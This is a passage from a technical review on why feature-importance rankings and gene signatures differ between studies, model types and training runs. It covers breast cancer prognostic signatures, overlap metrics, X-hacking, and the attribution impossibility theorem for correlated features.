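The top 70 genes were not clearly better at prediction either. Ein-Dor and colleagues built classifiers from the next 70 genes in the ranking, the 70 after those, and so on. Seven of these did as well as the top 70, including one that used the genes ranked 701 to 770. In more than 70% of 1,000 random divisions of the patients into training and test sets, at least one lower-ranked set of genes matched the top 70. The comparison is coarse because each test set had only 19 patients, so one patient changes the accuracy by about five percentage points.

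This happens because many genes each carry a little information and their ranks are nearly tied. Ein-Dor and colleagues found 1,234 genes associated with survival, allowing for about 10% false discoveries. The strongest correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5, and the random error in each was about 0.1, enough to move a gene hundreds of places. Known cancer genes such as EZH2 (rank 92) and NRAS (rank 260) ranked outside the top 70, so a laboratory studying only the listed genes would have overlooked them.

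Low overlap is therefore poor evidence that the listed genes are unrelated to survival. If about 1,100 of the 1,234 associations are real, two lists of 70 genes drawn at random from those 1,100 would share only four or five, even though every gene on either list would be a true finding. Low overlap is evidence against the claim that these particular 70 genes are the important ones.

### How many patients a reproducible list needs

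Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, turned this explanation into an estimate. They treat each measured correlation as the gene's true correlation plus random noise, with a variance of 1/(n − 3) for n patients. Each gene g then has some probability p_g of reaching the top K. Two separate studies both list it with probability p_g², so the expected overlap ratio is

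r = Σ p_g² / K,

with the sum running over all genes. If the same K genes always win, each of them has p_g = 1 and r = 1. If 140 genes each have an even chance of a place on a list of 70, r = 0.5. Adding patients reduces the noise and moves the probabilities towards 0 or 1, but slowly, because halving the typical error takes four times as many patients.

For one breast cancer dataset, Ein-Dor and colleagues estimated that the true correlations have a variance of 0.0045, or a standard deviation of 0.067. With 100 patients, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, which is larger than the differences between genes that researchers are trying to measure. In this model, two top-70 lists from 5,852 genes would overlap by about 4% with 100 patients, and a 50% overlap would require roughly 1,900 patients. The true correlations in a second breast cancer dataset are closer together, with a variance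 of 0.0030, so a 50% overlap would require about 2,800 patients. Ein-Dor and colleagues themselves concluded that a typical overlap of 50% would require several thousand patients.

Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, tested the effect of sample size on real data by combining eight datasets totaling 1,372 samples. The overlap between signatures rose linearly with sample size but was only 17% at 600 samples. If that trend continued, the overlap would reach 50% at around 1,800 samples, but that is three times the largest size Kim tested. The signatures' predictions converged with far fewer samples, agreeing for 95% of patients when each signature came from 300 samples.

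So the overlap ratio depends heavily on sample size. With 100 patients, the model predicts an overlap of only a few percent even when the ranking method works as intended, so an overlap that low doesn't show that either study went wrong.

### Whether the signatures agree about patients

In *Concordance among Gene-Expression–Based Predictors for Breast Cancer*, Fan, Oh and colleagues (2006) applied five published models to the same 295 patients. Two of the models, the 70-gene signature and the recurrence score, were entering clinical use. These two had only one gene in common, SCUBE2, but put 239 of the 295 patients (81%) in the same risk group. Fan and colleagues concluded that researchers should judge reproducibility by comparing predictions for individual patients rather than by gene overlap.

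Agreement on patients also needs a correction for chance. Both tests put most patients in the high-risk group, so two unrelated tests with the same proportions would agree on 53% of all patients. A correction of the same form as Kuncheva's index gives (0.81 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.59.

Fan and colleagues did not include the 76-gene signature. *Comparison of prognostic gene expression signatures for breast cancer* (Haibe-Kains, Desmedt and colleagues, 2008) compared it with the 70-gene signature and a 97-gene index of tumour grade in 198 patients whose data had not been used to develop any of the three.

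| Signatures compared | Patients | Agreement | Expected by chance | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70-gene and recurrence score | 295 | 81% | 53% | 0.59 |
| 70-gene and grade index | 198 | 88% | 55% | 0.73 |
| 76-gene and grade index | 198 | 76% | 57% | 0.45 |
| 70-gene and 76-gene | 198 | 71% | 57% | 0.32 |

The Amsterdam and Rotterdam signatures agreed on most patients, but not much more often than expected by chance. Unanimous agreement becomes rarer as more signatures are compared. Reyal, van Vliet and colleagues (2008), in *A comprehensive analysis of prognostic signatures reveals the high predictive capacity*, found that nine signatures performed about equally well overall, but all nine agreed on only 50% of samples, so the result for many patients would depend on which signature was used.

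Models with almost no genes in common can still make similar predictions, and the main reason seems to be proliferation, the rate at which tumour cells divide. In *Meta-analysis of gene expression profiles in breast cancer*, Wirapati, Sotiriou and colleagues (2008) identified 524 genes strongly associated with survival, and the activity of 71% of them closely followed proliferation. Two signatures can therefore pick up the same signal through different genes, as can happen whenever features are correlated.

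Drier and Domany tested whether the 70-gene and 76-gene lists have more in common than the genes they share. Using the 60 Rotterdam genes meant for tumours with oestrogen receptors, they found 18 biological processes over-represented in both lists, more than random lists usually produce. Most of these processes concerned cell division. Once they removed the genes linked to proliferation, the lists shared no more processes than random ones would. The gene overlap therefore understated how much the lists had in common, but the additional similarity came from proliferation, which doctors had long known to predict outcome.

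### Random genes also predict survival

Good predictions don't show that both gene lists in Fan and colleagues' study are sound, because signatures with no connection to cancer can also be associated with survival. In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tested such signatures on the same 295 patients. One came from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, and another from the brains of mice that had suffered social defeat. Both separated the patients into groups with significantly different survival.

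Venet and colleagues then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Twenty-eight of the published signatures were not significantly better than random, and 11 were worse than the median random set. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes predicted survival at the 5% significance level.

Venet and colleagues traced this to proliferation as well. In healthy tissue, they found the 131 genes whose activity most closely followed PCNA, a marker of dividing cells, and used the median activity of those genes as an index. In the tumours, 58% of all measured genes correlated with the index, so a random set of reasonable size almost always contains some. When they subtracted the part of each gene's activity that the index predicted, nearly all of the association with survival disappeared, for published and random signatures alike. Shuffling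 the index between patients before subtracting it had no such effect, so the adjustment itself was not what removed the association.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* (2013) objects that the unrelated signatures had weak effects, that Venet and colleagues did not specify in advance whether higher or lower activity should mean a worse outcome, and that they tested these signatures on only one group of patients. The first point is fair, since the unrelated signatures had hazard ratios (the ratio of death rates between the two groups) of 1.8 to 2.4, compared with a median of 3.8 for the published ones. But the comparison with random sets of equal size already takes effect strength into account. Specifying the direction in advance would roughly halve the success rate of large random sets, to about 45%, which is still far above what unrelated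 genes should achieve. Venet and colleagues also repeated the main comparison on a second group of patients, where only about 30% of published signatures beat the best 5% of random sets.

Random genes may predict outcomes less well in other diseases than in breast cancer. In pancreatic cancer, *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports that only 1,138 of more than 5 million random signatures predicted outcome in three separate groups of patients. That test was much stricter, so the rates are not directly comparable, but researchers evidently can't assume the breast cancer baseline holds for other cancers.

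Good prediction is thus weak evidence that a signature's genes have the biological role that its discoverers propose. *Prognostic gene expression signatures of breast cancer are lacking a sensible biological* (2021) concludes that none of 48 signatures has a sensible biological interpretation, because gene sets from other biological processes can replace each one without loss. This goes beyond the evidence, because even if prediction can't decide between the interpretations of several sets, other experiments might still support one of them. Venet and colleagues are more careful. They stress that they have not shown that proliferation drives the disease, and add that a marker can be useful in the clinic without explaining anything about mechanism.

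### Whether a reliable explanation must be stable

Gan and colleagues applied the same kind of resampling to 14 current ways of measuring feature importance, including random forests, penalised regression and several explainers for neural networks. They split each tabular dataset at random into training and test data 100 times, and compared the resulting rankings. Besides Jaccard similarity, they used average overlap, which is the mean of the overlap ratios at every list length up to K:

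AO = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K.

For Kuncheva's two example rankings, the first five ratios are 0, 0.50, 0.67, 0.50 and 0.80. The average overlap at K = 5 is therefore 0.49, although the top-5 overlap ratio is 0.80. A disagreement about the first feature reduces the average the most because it can lower the ratio at every length.

The average overlap expected by chance is (K + 1) / (2d) for d features. With K = 10, that is 0.34 for Gan and colleagues' dry bean dataset, which has 16 features, and almost zero for a tumour dataset with 13,244 genes. Their formula does not subtract this chance level, so a moderate score means much less for the beans than for the tumours.

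The scores ranged from almost 0 to more than 0.9, sometimes on the same data. On a DNA-sequencing dataset, permutation importance with a random forest scored above 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. On a genetic dataset with 4,088 features and only 71 samples, about as many samples as the Amsterdam group had used for training, neural networks scored close to 0.

Their finding that accuracy does not predict stability rests partly on comparing the methods within each dataset. Accuracy and stability were significantly related in only two datasets, and in one of these the relationship arose because the neural networks did badly on both. No single method was significantly more stable on the datasets where it was more accurate. The comparison within datasets has limited power because the methods were often about equally accurate, but it does show that equally accurate methods can differ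 greatly in stability.

When a study claims to have found the genes most strongly associated with survival, the gene lists support Gan and colleagues' argument that a reliable result, meaning one close to the ground truth, must be stable. The noise that makes two lists disagree also makes each list inaccurate. In the 2006 model, a 70-gene list from a study of 100 patients would contain only about 13% of the true top 70.

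Low overlap counts against a claim only if the claim depends on which features made the list. The weaker claim that each listed gene is associated with survival can be true of two lists with almost no overlap, as it was for the lists drawn from 1,100 real associations. Nearly any of the lists would also support the claim that tumours with fast-dividing cells tend to have worse outcomes.

With enough data, a list could also become stable and still be a poor guide to the biology. Ein-Dor and colleagues suggest that breast cancer may consist of several subgroups, each with its own master genes that control whether the tumour spreads. Such a gene could correlate strongly with survival in its own subgroup but weakly in the others, so it might rank low across all patients. Repeated studies of many thousands of patients from all the subgroups would then produce nearly the same list, without that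 gene.

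## Neural networks and tabular models: what was varied between the runs

In the breast cancer studies, the gene lists differed because they came from different sets of patients. Most studies of neural networks retrain on the same data, so their overlap ratios depend on what else differs between the runs. Two networks may start from different random weights, or from identical weights but with the training examples in a different order, and papers often describe both as a change of seed.

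### Starting weights, data order and dropout

Apicella and colleagues trained networks in pools of 100. Depending on the pool, the networks differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the training data, only in which units dropout switched off at each step, or in all three. For the three tabular datasets (recordings of spoken letters, handwritten digits reduced to 64 pixels, and waveforms), they used a small network with two hidden layers. For the two image datasets, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes), they used a 20-layer convolutional network. They repeated this for each of four batch sizes, training 80 pools and 8,000 networks in total.

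Apicella and colleagues compared only the networks in each pool's Rashomon set, meaning those whose held-out error rate was within a tolerance ε of the lowest in the pool. They used the lowest error rate in the pool because nobody can list every network that an architecture could represent. They varied ε from 0.001 to 0.03. At the smallest values, membership depends partly on chance. For example, the waveform test set has 1,000 examples, so at ε = 0.001 a network is excluded if it makes two more mistakes than the best one.

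The overlap ratio was computed at the top 5, 10, 20 and 25% of features for every pair of networks that predicted the same class for an input. None of the four attribution methods relies on random sampling, so differences between the lists of top features come from the networks and not from randomness in the methods.

On the tabular datasets, the top-K features generally overlapped least between networks with different starting weights. Overlap was higher when only the data order or only the dropout changed, and changing everything at once lowered it about as much as changing the starting weights did. This pattern held for all four attribution methods and all four values of K, although conditions with similar scores occasionally switched order.

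On the tabular data, changing the starting weights produced the widest range of accuracies, so fewer networks came close to the best one and the Rashomon sets were small. Yet the networks in these small sets disagreed more about features than those in the larger sets produced by changing the order of the training data, so the size of a Rashomon set was a poor predictor of how much its networks disagreed.

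All runs with fixed starting weights used the same seed, number 0. The results for data order and dropout therefore apply to a single starting point, and another might have given more or less overlap. Seed 0 may have been slightly worse than average for the waveforms, since networks that started from it averaged 83.2 to 83.9% accuracy, compared with 84.0 to 84.5% for networks with varied starting weights.

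### Why the gap was smaller on images

On the two image datasets, the source of randomness made much less difference. Apicella and colleagues suggest several reasons. One is that the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image covers about 307 of its 3,072 values, so incidental agreement is more likely than on a table where 10% is only a handful of features.

This is true only in the sense that two random lists of 307 values will almost certainly share something. The chance level of the overlap ratio, K/d, is about 10% for any top-10% list. What changes is the spread around that level. The variance of the number of features that two random lists share is

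K × (K/d) × (1 − K/d) × (d − K)/(d − 1).

The top 10% is 2 of 21 features for the waveforms and 307 of 3,072 values for CIFAR-10. If these were picked at random for each model, the number shared by two models would have a standard deviation of 0.40 on the waveforms, or 20 percentage points of the overlap ratio, and 5.0 on CIFAR-10, or 1.6 points. About one random pair in five would have an overlap ratio of at least 0.5 on the waveforms, but almost none would on CIFAR-10. A high ratio for a single pair is thus more likely to be a coincidence on the waveforms than on CIFAR-10. Chance could still matter on images if, for example, most networks rank pixels near the centre highly, but the number of values selected would not be the reason.

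A better explanation may be that training these image networks is unstable, so any small change has about the same effect. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a similar but smaller network on CIFAR-10, with 100 runs for each source of randomness. Two networks disagreed on 10.7% of test images when only the starting weights differed, 10.6% when only the data order differed, and 10.5% when only rounding in the graphics-card software differed. Changing a single weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows produced roughly as much variability as the other sources did. Summers and Dinneen measured predictions, not attributions, but if every change alters the trained network equally, we would expect similar overlap ratios too.

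This doesn't explain why the tabular networks behaved differently. Apicella and colleagues note that their design can't separate the effect of the data type from that of the architecture, because each data type had its own architecture. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also differed, at 0.001 for the tables and 0.1 for the images. Smaller steps may keep a network closer to its starting weights, which would then matter more.

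### Removing one training example

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, compared changing the seed with an even smaller change, removing one example from the training data. For each kind of change, they trained 500 networks on every tabular dataset and 200 on every image dataset. They explained each prediction with its gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, and computed the overlap of the top 5 features between networks.

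They also measured the overlap between one network's top-5 lists for two unrelated inputs. This baseline is more demanding than K/d because some features rank highly for nearly every input.

| Dataset | Same network, unrelated inputs | Same input, new seed | Same input, one example removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Adult (incomes) | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Seizure | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
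| Warfarin (drug doses) | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Colon (tissue images) | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The baselines in the first column come from the seed experiment, and those from the other experiment differ by at most 0.05. Replacing K/d in Kuncheva's formula with this baseline lowers the overlap from 0.76 to 0.47 for Taiwanese Credit and from 0.27 to 0.09 for German Credit. On the seizure data, two networks' explanations of the same recording overlapped no more than one network's explanations of two unrelated recordings.

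On six of the seven datasets, changing the seed lowered the overlap more than removing one example did. The two image datasets differ sharply from each other, so the small gap that Apicella and colleagues found on images may not generalise.

Black and colleagues also prove that identical predictions put almost no constraint on gradients. A two-class network predicts one class when its score is above zero and the other when it is below. One can replace the score on either side with nearly any other function, shifted up or down to stay on that side of zero. This changes no predictions, but the gradients away from the boundary can be anything. Explanations can therefore be dissimilar even within pairs that predict the same class, which are the only pairs Apicella and colleagues compared.

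### Degrees of independence

What two runs share is more informative than whether they used different seeds. Two networks that differ by one training example share their starting weights and nearly all their data. Text classifiers often share even more, because they start from the same pretrained language model. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) reports on 200 classifiers trained this way, where the seed controlled only the data order, the dropout and the starting weights of a small final part of the network. In the loan and income models of Hwang and colleagues, by contrast, the training seed also controlled model selection, so two runs could end up with different settings.

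Networks with entirely new starting weights still share their training data. Resampling the data, as Ein-Dor and colleagues did with patients, removes part of what the runs share, and using new patients removes nearly all of it.

The same ratio therefore means different things in different studies. An overlap of 0.92 after removing one patient from the warfarin data is weak evidence of stability, since a new seed lowered it to 0.67. An overlap of 0.49 after removing one loan applicant from about 800 is strong evidence of instability, because almost nothing had changed. The more two runs share, the weaker their agreement is as evidence of stability and the stronger their disagreement is as evidence of instability. Models with much in common can also make the same errors.

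### Changing the kind of model

Two runs can also share their data but differ in the kind of model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five models on each of 24 tabular datasets, with three seeds. Four were built from decision trees. One of these was a random forest, and the other three (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) used gradient boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The fifth model was logistic regression, a linear model that adds up the features with fixed weights.

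Thackshanaramana kept only the inputs for which all five models predicted the same class, on average 68% of the test data, and compared the SHAP scores of every pair of models, for a total of 93,510 comparisons. The measure was Spearman's rank correlation over all features, so the results can't be converted into overlap ratios.

The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression. The gap was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 datasets. Other linear models behaved like logistic regression, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.83 among themselves and 0.39 to 0.47 with the trees.

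A separate comparison added neural networks:

| Models compared | Mean rank correlation | Share of pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear model and tree model | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural network and tree model | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear model and neural network | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Neural networks hardly fit the pattern. Two neural networks agreed with each other only slightly more than a tree model and a linear model did. Thackshanaramana attributes this to the randomness of training and acknowledges it as a limitation.

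The study also reports how often the top-3 lists differed, which is closer to the overlap ratio. Across 20 of the datasets, 76.8% of pairs differed in at least one of the top three features and 8.0% had none in common. The other differing pairs shared one or two features, so the mean overlap ratio at K = 3 lies between 0.46 and 0.69. In XGBoost models predicting income from census data, the main features were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation, while in logistic regression they were education, sex and age.

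Thackshanaramana calls a smaller experiment the paper's central result. With the data split fixed, XGBoost models with different seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression had 0.369. However, XGBoost at its default settings uses every row and column for every tree, so it makes no random choices for a seed to change. The 1.000 almost certainly comes from comparing identical models. The 0.676 between different tree models is a fairer reference point, and it is much closer to 0.369.

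The explainer also changed with the model. The tree models used an exact version of SHAP designed for trees, and logistic regression used a general version based on sampling. Repeated runs of the sampling version varied little, so noise is not the problem, but the two versions could still differ systematically. When Thackshanaramana applied LIME to all the models on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's local linear approximations, which make all models look more linear. That is plausible, but using two versions of SHAP could also account for part of the original gap.

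Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, also find that feature importance can vary substantially between kinds of model, and they question the common practice of interpreting data through only one. They extend the Rashomon set to cover several kinds of model and their settings at once, and admit any model whose error is close to the best found overall. This is stricter than the comparison above, in which logistic regression was on average 3.5 percentage points less accurate than XGBoost.

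### How interactions produce the gap

Thackshanaramana explains the gap by interactions, which occur when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A linear model can't represent them. If the features are independent, its SHAP score for feature j is

φ_j = w_j (x_j − mean of x_j),

where w_j is the feature's weight, so the values of the other features make no difference. A tree can split on one feature and then on another, so its score for the first can depend on the second.

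Suppose a bank records whether an applicant has a steady income, a deposit and an existing account, each as 0 or 1, and all eight combinations are equally common. The true score is income × deposit + 0.4 × account. A tree model can learn this exactly, while the best linear approximation is 0.5 × income + 0.5 × deposit + 0.4 × account − 0.25. If the bank approves scores of at least 0.7, the two models make the same decision in all eight cases, approving only applicants who have both an income and a deposit.

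The models nevertheless explain some of these decisions differently. For an applicant with none of the three, the SHAP scores are:

| Model | Income | Deposit | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.20 |
| Linear | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.20 |

The missing account is the main reason for refusal in the tree model but ranks last in the linear model, and both explanations are faithful to their models. In the tree model, a missing income matters less when the deposit is missing too, because either absence alone makes the product zero.

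Thackshanaramana's theorem generalises this. It states that if the true function contains at least one interaction, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement stays above some positive constant however much data there is. The argument is that two tree models approach the true function as the data grow, so their SHAP scores converge, while a linear model approaches a different function. If the true function has no interactions, the theorem predicts no gap.

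The proof has a weak step. It derives the agreement between two tree models' explanations from the fact that the models predict the same classes, but a tree model and a linear model can also predict the same classes, as in the bank example. If SHAP explained the predicted class, those two models would have identical explanations. Their explanations differ only when SHAP explains the underlying score, and models that predict the same classes can have different scores, even if both are tree models. The mechanism is real, but the theorem does not establish it as generally as stated.

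The paper's evidence that more interactions widen the gap is also indirect. Agreement between tree and linear models fell to 0.287 on datasets with more than 50 features, where more interactions are possible. But these datasets also have more unimportant features, and noise in how those features are ranked can lower Spearman's correlation.

### A reliability score for individual predictions

Thackshanaramana proposes checking each prediction separately with a reliability score R(x), the average rank correlation over all pairs of models that predict the same class for input x. To test the score, Thackshanaramana computed it from four of the models and checked whether the fifth agreed with them. The fifth model agreed 89.2% of the time when R was above 0.7 and 34.1% of the time when R was below 0.5.

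The score is clearly informative about the explanation that another model from this group would produce for the prediction. However, the cut-offs come from the same datasets as the test, and Thackshanaramana describes the score as a heuristic without formal guarantees.

The average score also depends on which models are included. Calculated from the mean correlations for each pair of models, it is about 0.56 for all five. Leaving out logistic regression raises it to 0.66, even though the tree models are unchanged. An analyst could therefore make explanations look more reliable just by adding another version of gradient boosting.

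### Choosing a model for its explanation

When equally accurate models have different explanations, someone can pick the model whose explanation they prefer. *X Hacking* (2024) calls this practice X-hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses until one gives a significant result. The paper demonstrates it with automated machine learning (AutoML), software that trains many models and returns the best. A user can pick a model with the explanation they want from those the software has already trained, or run a custom search for models that combine good accuracy with the desired SHAP values.

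A company that wanted to keep sex out of the explanation on the census data could choose XGBoost over logistic regression. Retraining with new seeds would not reveal this, because at default settings every retrained copy would have the same top-3 list and the overlap ratio would be 1.

In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) measure how much room there is for such a choice. For each feature, they compute the share of near-optimal models that include it in their top k. Explanation hackability is 1 minus the largest of these shares. A value of 0.6 means that the most widely shared feature is in the top k of only 40% of the near-optimal models.

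Woźnica and colleagues state that when hackability is 0, no manipulation is possible without losing accuracy. This is too strong, because hackability is 0 as long as the models share at least one feature. In the earlier example, four lists of six features had a mean overlap ratio of 0.33 because they shared two features and nothing else. Their hackability would be 0, yet a user could still choose between four different sets for the other four places.

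They applied the measure to two AutoML systems, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. Hackability was close to 0 on most datasets for AutoGluon when the tolerance was small. It was markedly higher and varied more for H2O, and the difference persisted at every tolerance. They conclude that H2O's users face a considerably higher risk of x-hacking than AutoGluon's.

AutoGluon's near-optimal models agreed with each other more than H2O's did, even though AutoGluon's included several kinds of tree model and H2O's were mostly gradient boosting. This suggests that disagreement does not come mainly from mixing kinds of model.

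Part of the difference may come from how Woźnica and colleagues measured importance. They used permutation importance for all of AutoGluon's models, but for H2O they used the network's weights for neural networks and permutation importance for most of the rest, computed separately for combined models. Two H2O models could therefore rank features differently because their importance was measured differently. Woźnica and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with a cap of 20 models for H2O. The cap is unlikely to explain the result, because a feature is more likely to appear in every list by chance when there are fewer models, which would lower H2O's hackability. A rerun with one importance method for every model would show how much of the difference remains.

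## Correlated features: why equally good models rank them differently

Tree models and linear models can rank features differently because they fit different functions. Two models of the same kind can also disagree if some features carry nearly the same information, because a model can use any one of them and predict about equally well. For example, a widely used breast cancer dataset from Wisconsin has 30 features that describe cell nuclei, including radius, perimeter and area. Twenty-one pairs of these features have a correlation above 0.9 in absolute value.

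### What interchangeable features do to the overlap ratio

Suppose features A and B are interchangeable, and each model relies on just one of them, at random. Two models both use A with probability 1/4 and both use B with probability 1/4, so their expected top-1 overlap is 1/2. With m interchangeable features, two models both use any particular one with probability 1/m². Summing over the m features gives an expected overlap of 1/m, or 0.2 for five features.

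This can make the overlap between longer lists look random. Suppose 50 features form ten groups of five interchangeable features, and each model uses one feature from each group. With K = 10, two models pick the same feature from a group with probability 1/5, so the expected overlap ratio is 0.2, which equals the chance level of K/d = 10/50. Kuncheva's index would therefore average 0, as it does for random lists, even though all the models rely on the same ten kinds of information. Counting groups instead of features would give an overlap of 1 for every pair of models.

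The ratio can also miss a disagreement. Suppose each model uses both A and B but ranks them in a random order. If A and B take the first two places, the top-2 sets are always identical and the ratio is 1, although two models disagree about the top feature half of the time. If A and B take second and third place, their order determines which one is in the top 2, and the expected top-2 ratio is 0.75.

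### Why boosted trees favour one of two similar features

In gradient boosting, each tree fits the errors of the earlier ones, so a small early advantage for feature A over a correlated feature B can grow. If the first tree splits on A, perhaps because of a tiny numerical difference, that split captures only part of A's relationship with the outcome. The remaining errors then correlate slightly more with A than with B, so later trees are more likely to split on A. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) call this first-mover bias in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*.

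One experiment used synthetic data with groups of five equally important features, correlated at 0.9. As trees were added to a single model, a growing share of each group's importance went to one feature. That share stayed flat when the same number of trees was divided among independently trained models and the importances were averaged.

Their comparison of a single model of about 15,000 trees with an average over independent models is harder to interpret. With correlated features, the single model's rankings were less stable, with a mean Spearman correlation between repeats of 0.938 compared with 0.977. But they were also less stable with uncorrelated features (0.955 compared with 0.973), and the single model's prediction errors were about a quarter larger. First-mover bias may explain why the gap in stability is wider when features are correlated, but not why there is a gap when they are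 uncorrelated.

### The Attribution Impossibility theorem

In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if equally good models order some pair of features differently. Write φ_j(f) for the attribution of feature j in model f. The definitions are:

- A ranking is faithful to model f if it places j above k whenever φ_j(f) > φ_k(f).
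- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model.
- It is complete if, for every pair of features, it places one above the other.

This sense of "faithful" is narrower than usual, because it takes the attribution scores as given and requires only that the ranking match them.

The proof has four steps:

1. Take two models, f and f′, such that j scores higher than k in f, and k scores higher than j in f′.
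2. A complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other. Suppose it places j above k.
3. If the ranking is stable, it also places j above k for f′.
4. To be faithful to f′, it must place k above j, which contradicts step 3.

If the ranking places k above j in step 2 instead, the same contradiction arises with f.

Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The theorem is correct, but it amounts to little more than the observation that one list can't match two different lists. Correlation matters only for a separate argument, not part of the proof, that two models that rank the features differently exist. If two features play exactly the same role in the data, swapping them inside a model produces another model with the same expected error and the two features' scores exchanged.

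That argument is exact only for fully interchangeable features, and high correlation does not make features interchangeable. In the breast cancer data, the perimeter and area of the largest nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance. Their order across training runs was nearly random, with a flip rate of 48%. Average area and the average number of concave points in the outline have a correlation of 0.82 but differ in importance, and their flip rate was only 2%. In data from the loan company Lending Club, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions and the order never changed.

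Some of the flips came from the data rather than the seed, because each run also used a different train-test split. Of the 435 feature pairs in the breast cancer data, 162 had a flip rate above 10%. Fixing the split reduced this number to 102.

### How unequal the scores become

Caraker and colleagues also estimate how much more credit the first-chosen feature gets. Let ρ be the correlation between two features and T the number of trees. Once the model has used the first feature, only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the second feature's variance is still new information. From this they derive that the first feature gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits and the second gets (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²), so the ratio of their attributions is

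1 / (1 − ρ²).

At ρ = 0.9 this is 1/0.19, or about 5.3. With 100 trees, the first feature would get 84 splits and the second 16.

Unlike the theorem, this result needs extra assumptions. A feature's attribution must be proportional to its number of splits, the first feature must absorb all the signal it shares with the second, and each tree's choice must be roughly independent of earlier choices. The derivation also assumes normally distributed features and shallow trees. It works best for pairs, because in larger groups the predicted split counts sum to more than the total number of splits. For a group of five features with ρ = 0.9, the predicted counts sum to 148 when 100 one-split trees make only 100 splits.

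The measured ratios at ρ = 0.9 were much lower:

| Tree depth | Ratio of splits at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 2.49 |
| Formula | 5.26 |

Caraker and colleagues explain the result for depth 1 by noting that a single split can capture at most 2/π, or 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Multiplying ρ² by 2/π in the formula lowers the predicted ratio to 2.06, close to the measured 1.99. The correction doesn't explain the deeper trees, whose ratios depend much less on the correlation. At depth 10, for example, the ratio was already 2.23 at ρ = 0.3. Caraker and colleagues describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

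The ratio also depends on the kind of model. In a random forest, the trees train independently, so the features used in one tree don't affect which features are used in the next, and the predicted ratio approaches 1 as the forest grows. The lasso, a linear model that sets many weights to exactly zero, may keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others, which makes the ratio infinite.

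### A survey of 77 datasets

Caraker and colleagues measured how common the problem is by training 20 boosted models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%, meaning at least 3 of the 20 models disagreed with the rest about the pair's order. By this measure, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

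A single pair of features is enough to make a dataset unstable, even if neither feature matters much. The survey therefore doesn't support the paper's opening statement that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets. It also provides little information about top-K overlap, because a swap near the bottom of the ranking doesn't change the overlap.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative estimate, because 20 models can miss a flip rate slightly above 10%. But 20 models can also overstate a flip rate. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% would exceed the 10% threshold about 7.5% of the time, so a dataset with dozens of such pairs would probably have at least one that does. This may partly explain why nearly all the datasets with many features counted as unstable.

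The problem also occurs outside boosting. When Caraker and colleagues trained 20 neural networks on the breast cancer data, 380 of the 435 feature pairs had a flip rate above 10%. Rerunning the explainer on a single network produced only 47 such pairs, so most of the disagreement came from differences between the networks.

### Averaging attributions over many models

If A gets the credit in half of the models and B gets it in the other half, averaging the scores gives each feature about half of the credit. Averaging over M independent models divides the variance of a score by M.

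Caraker and colleagues built DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) based on this idea. The method trains 200 boosted models with randomly chosen settings and gives each tree only 10 to 50% of the features, so that different models use different members of a correlated group. It then discards the less accurate models, selects up to 30 that differ most in how they use the features, and averages their SHAP scores.

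On the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found that the mean Spearman correlation between repeated analyses was 0.376 when they explained only the best of 30 tuned models and 0.925 when they used DASH. Averaging models trained with different seeds reached about 0.86, and on synthetic data it did as well as DASH. Most of the benefit therefore comes from averaging independent models rather than from how DASH selects them. All the breast cancer repeats used the same data split, so these figures don't include the variation that new patients would add.

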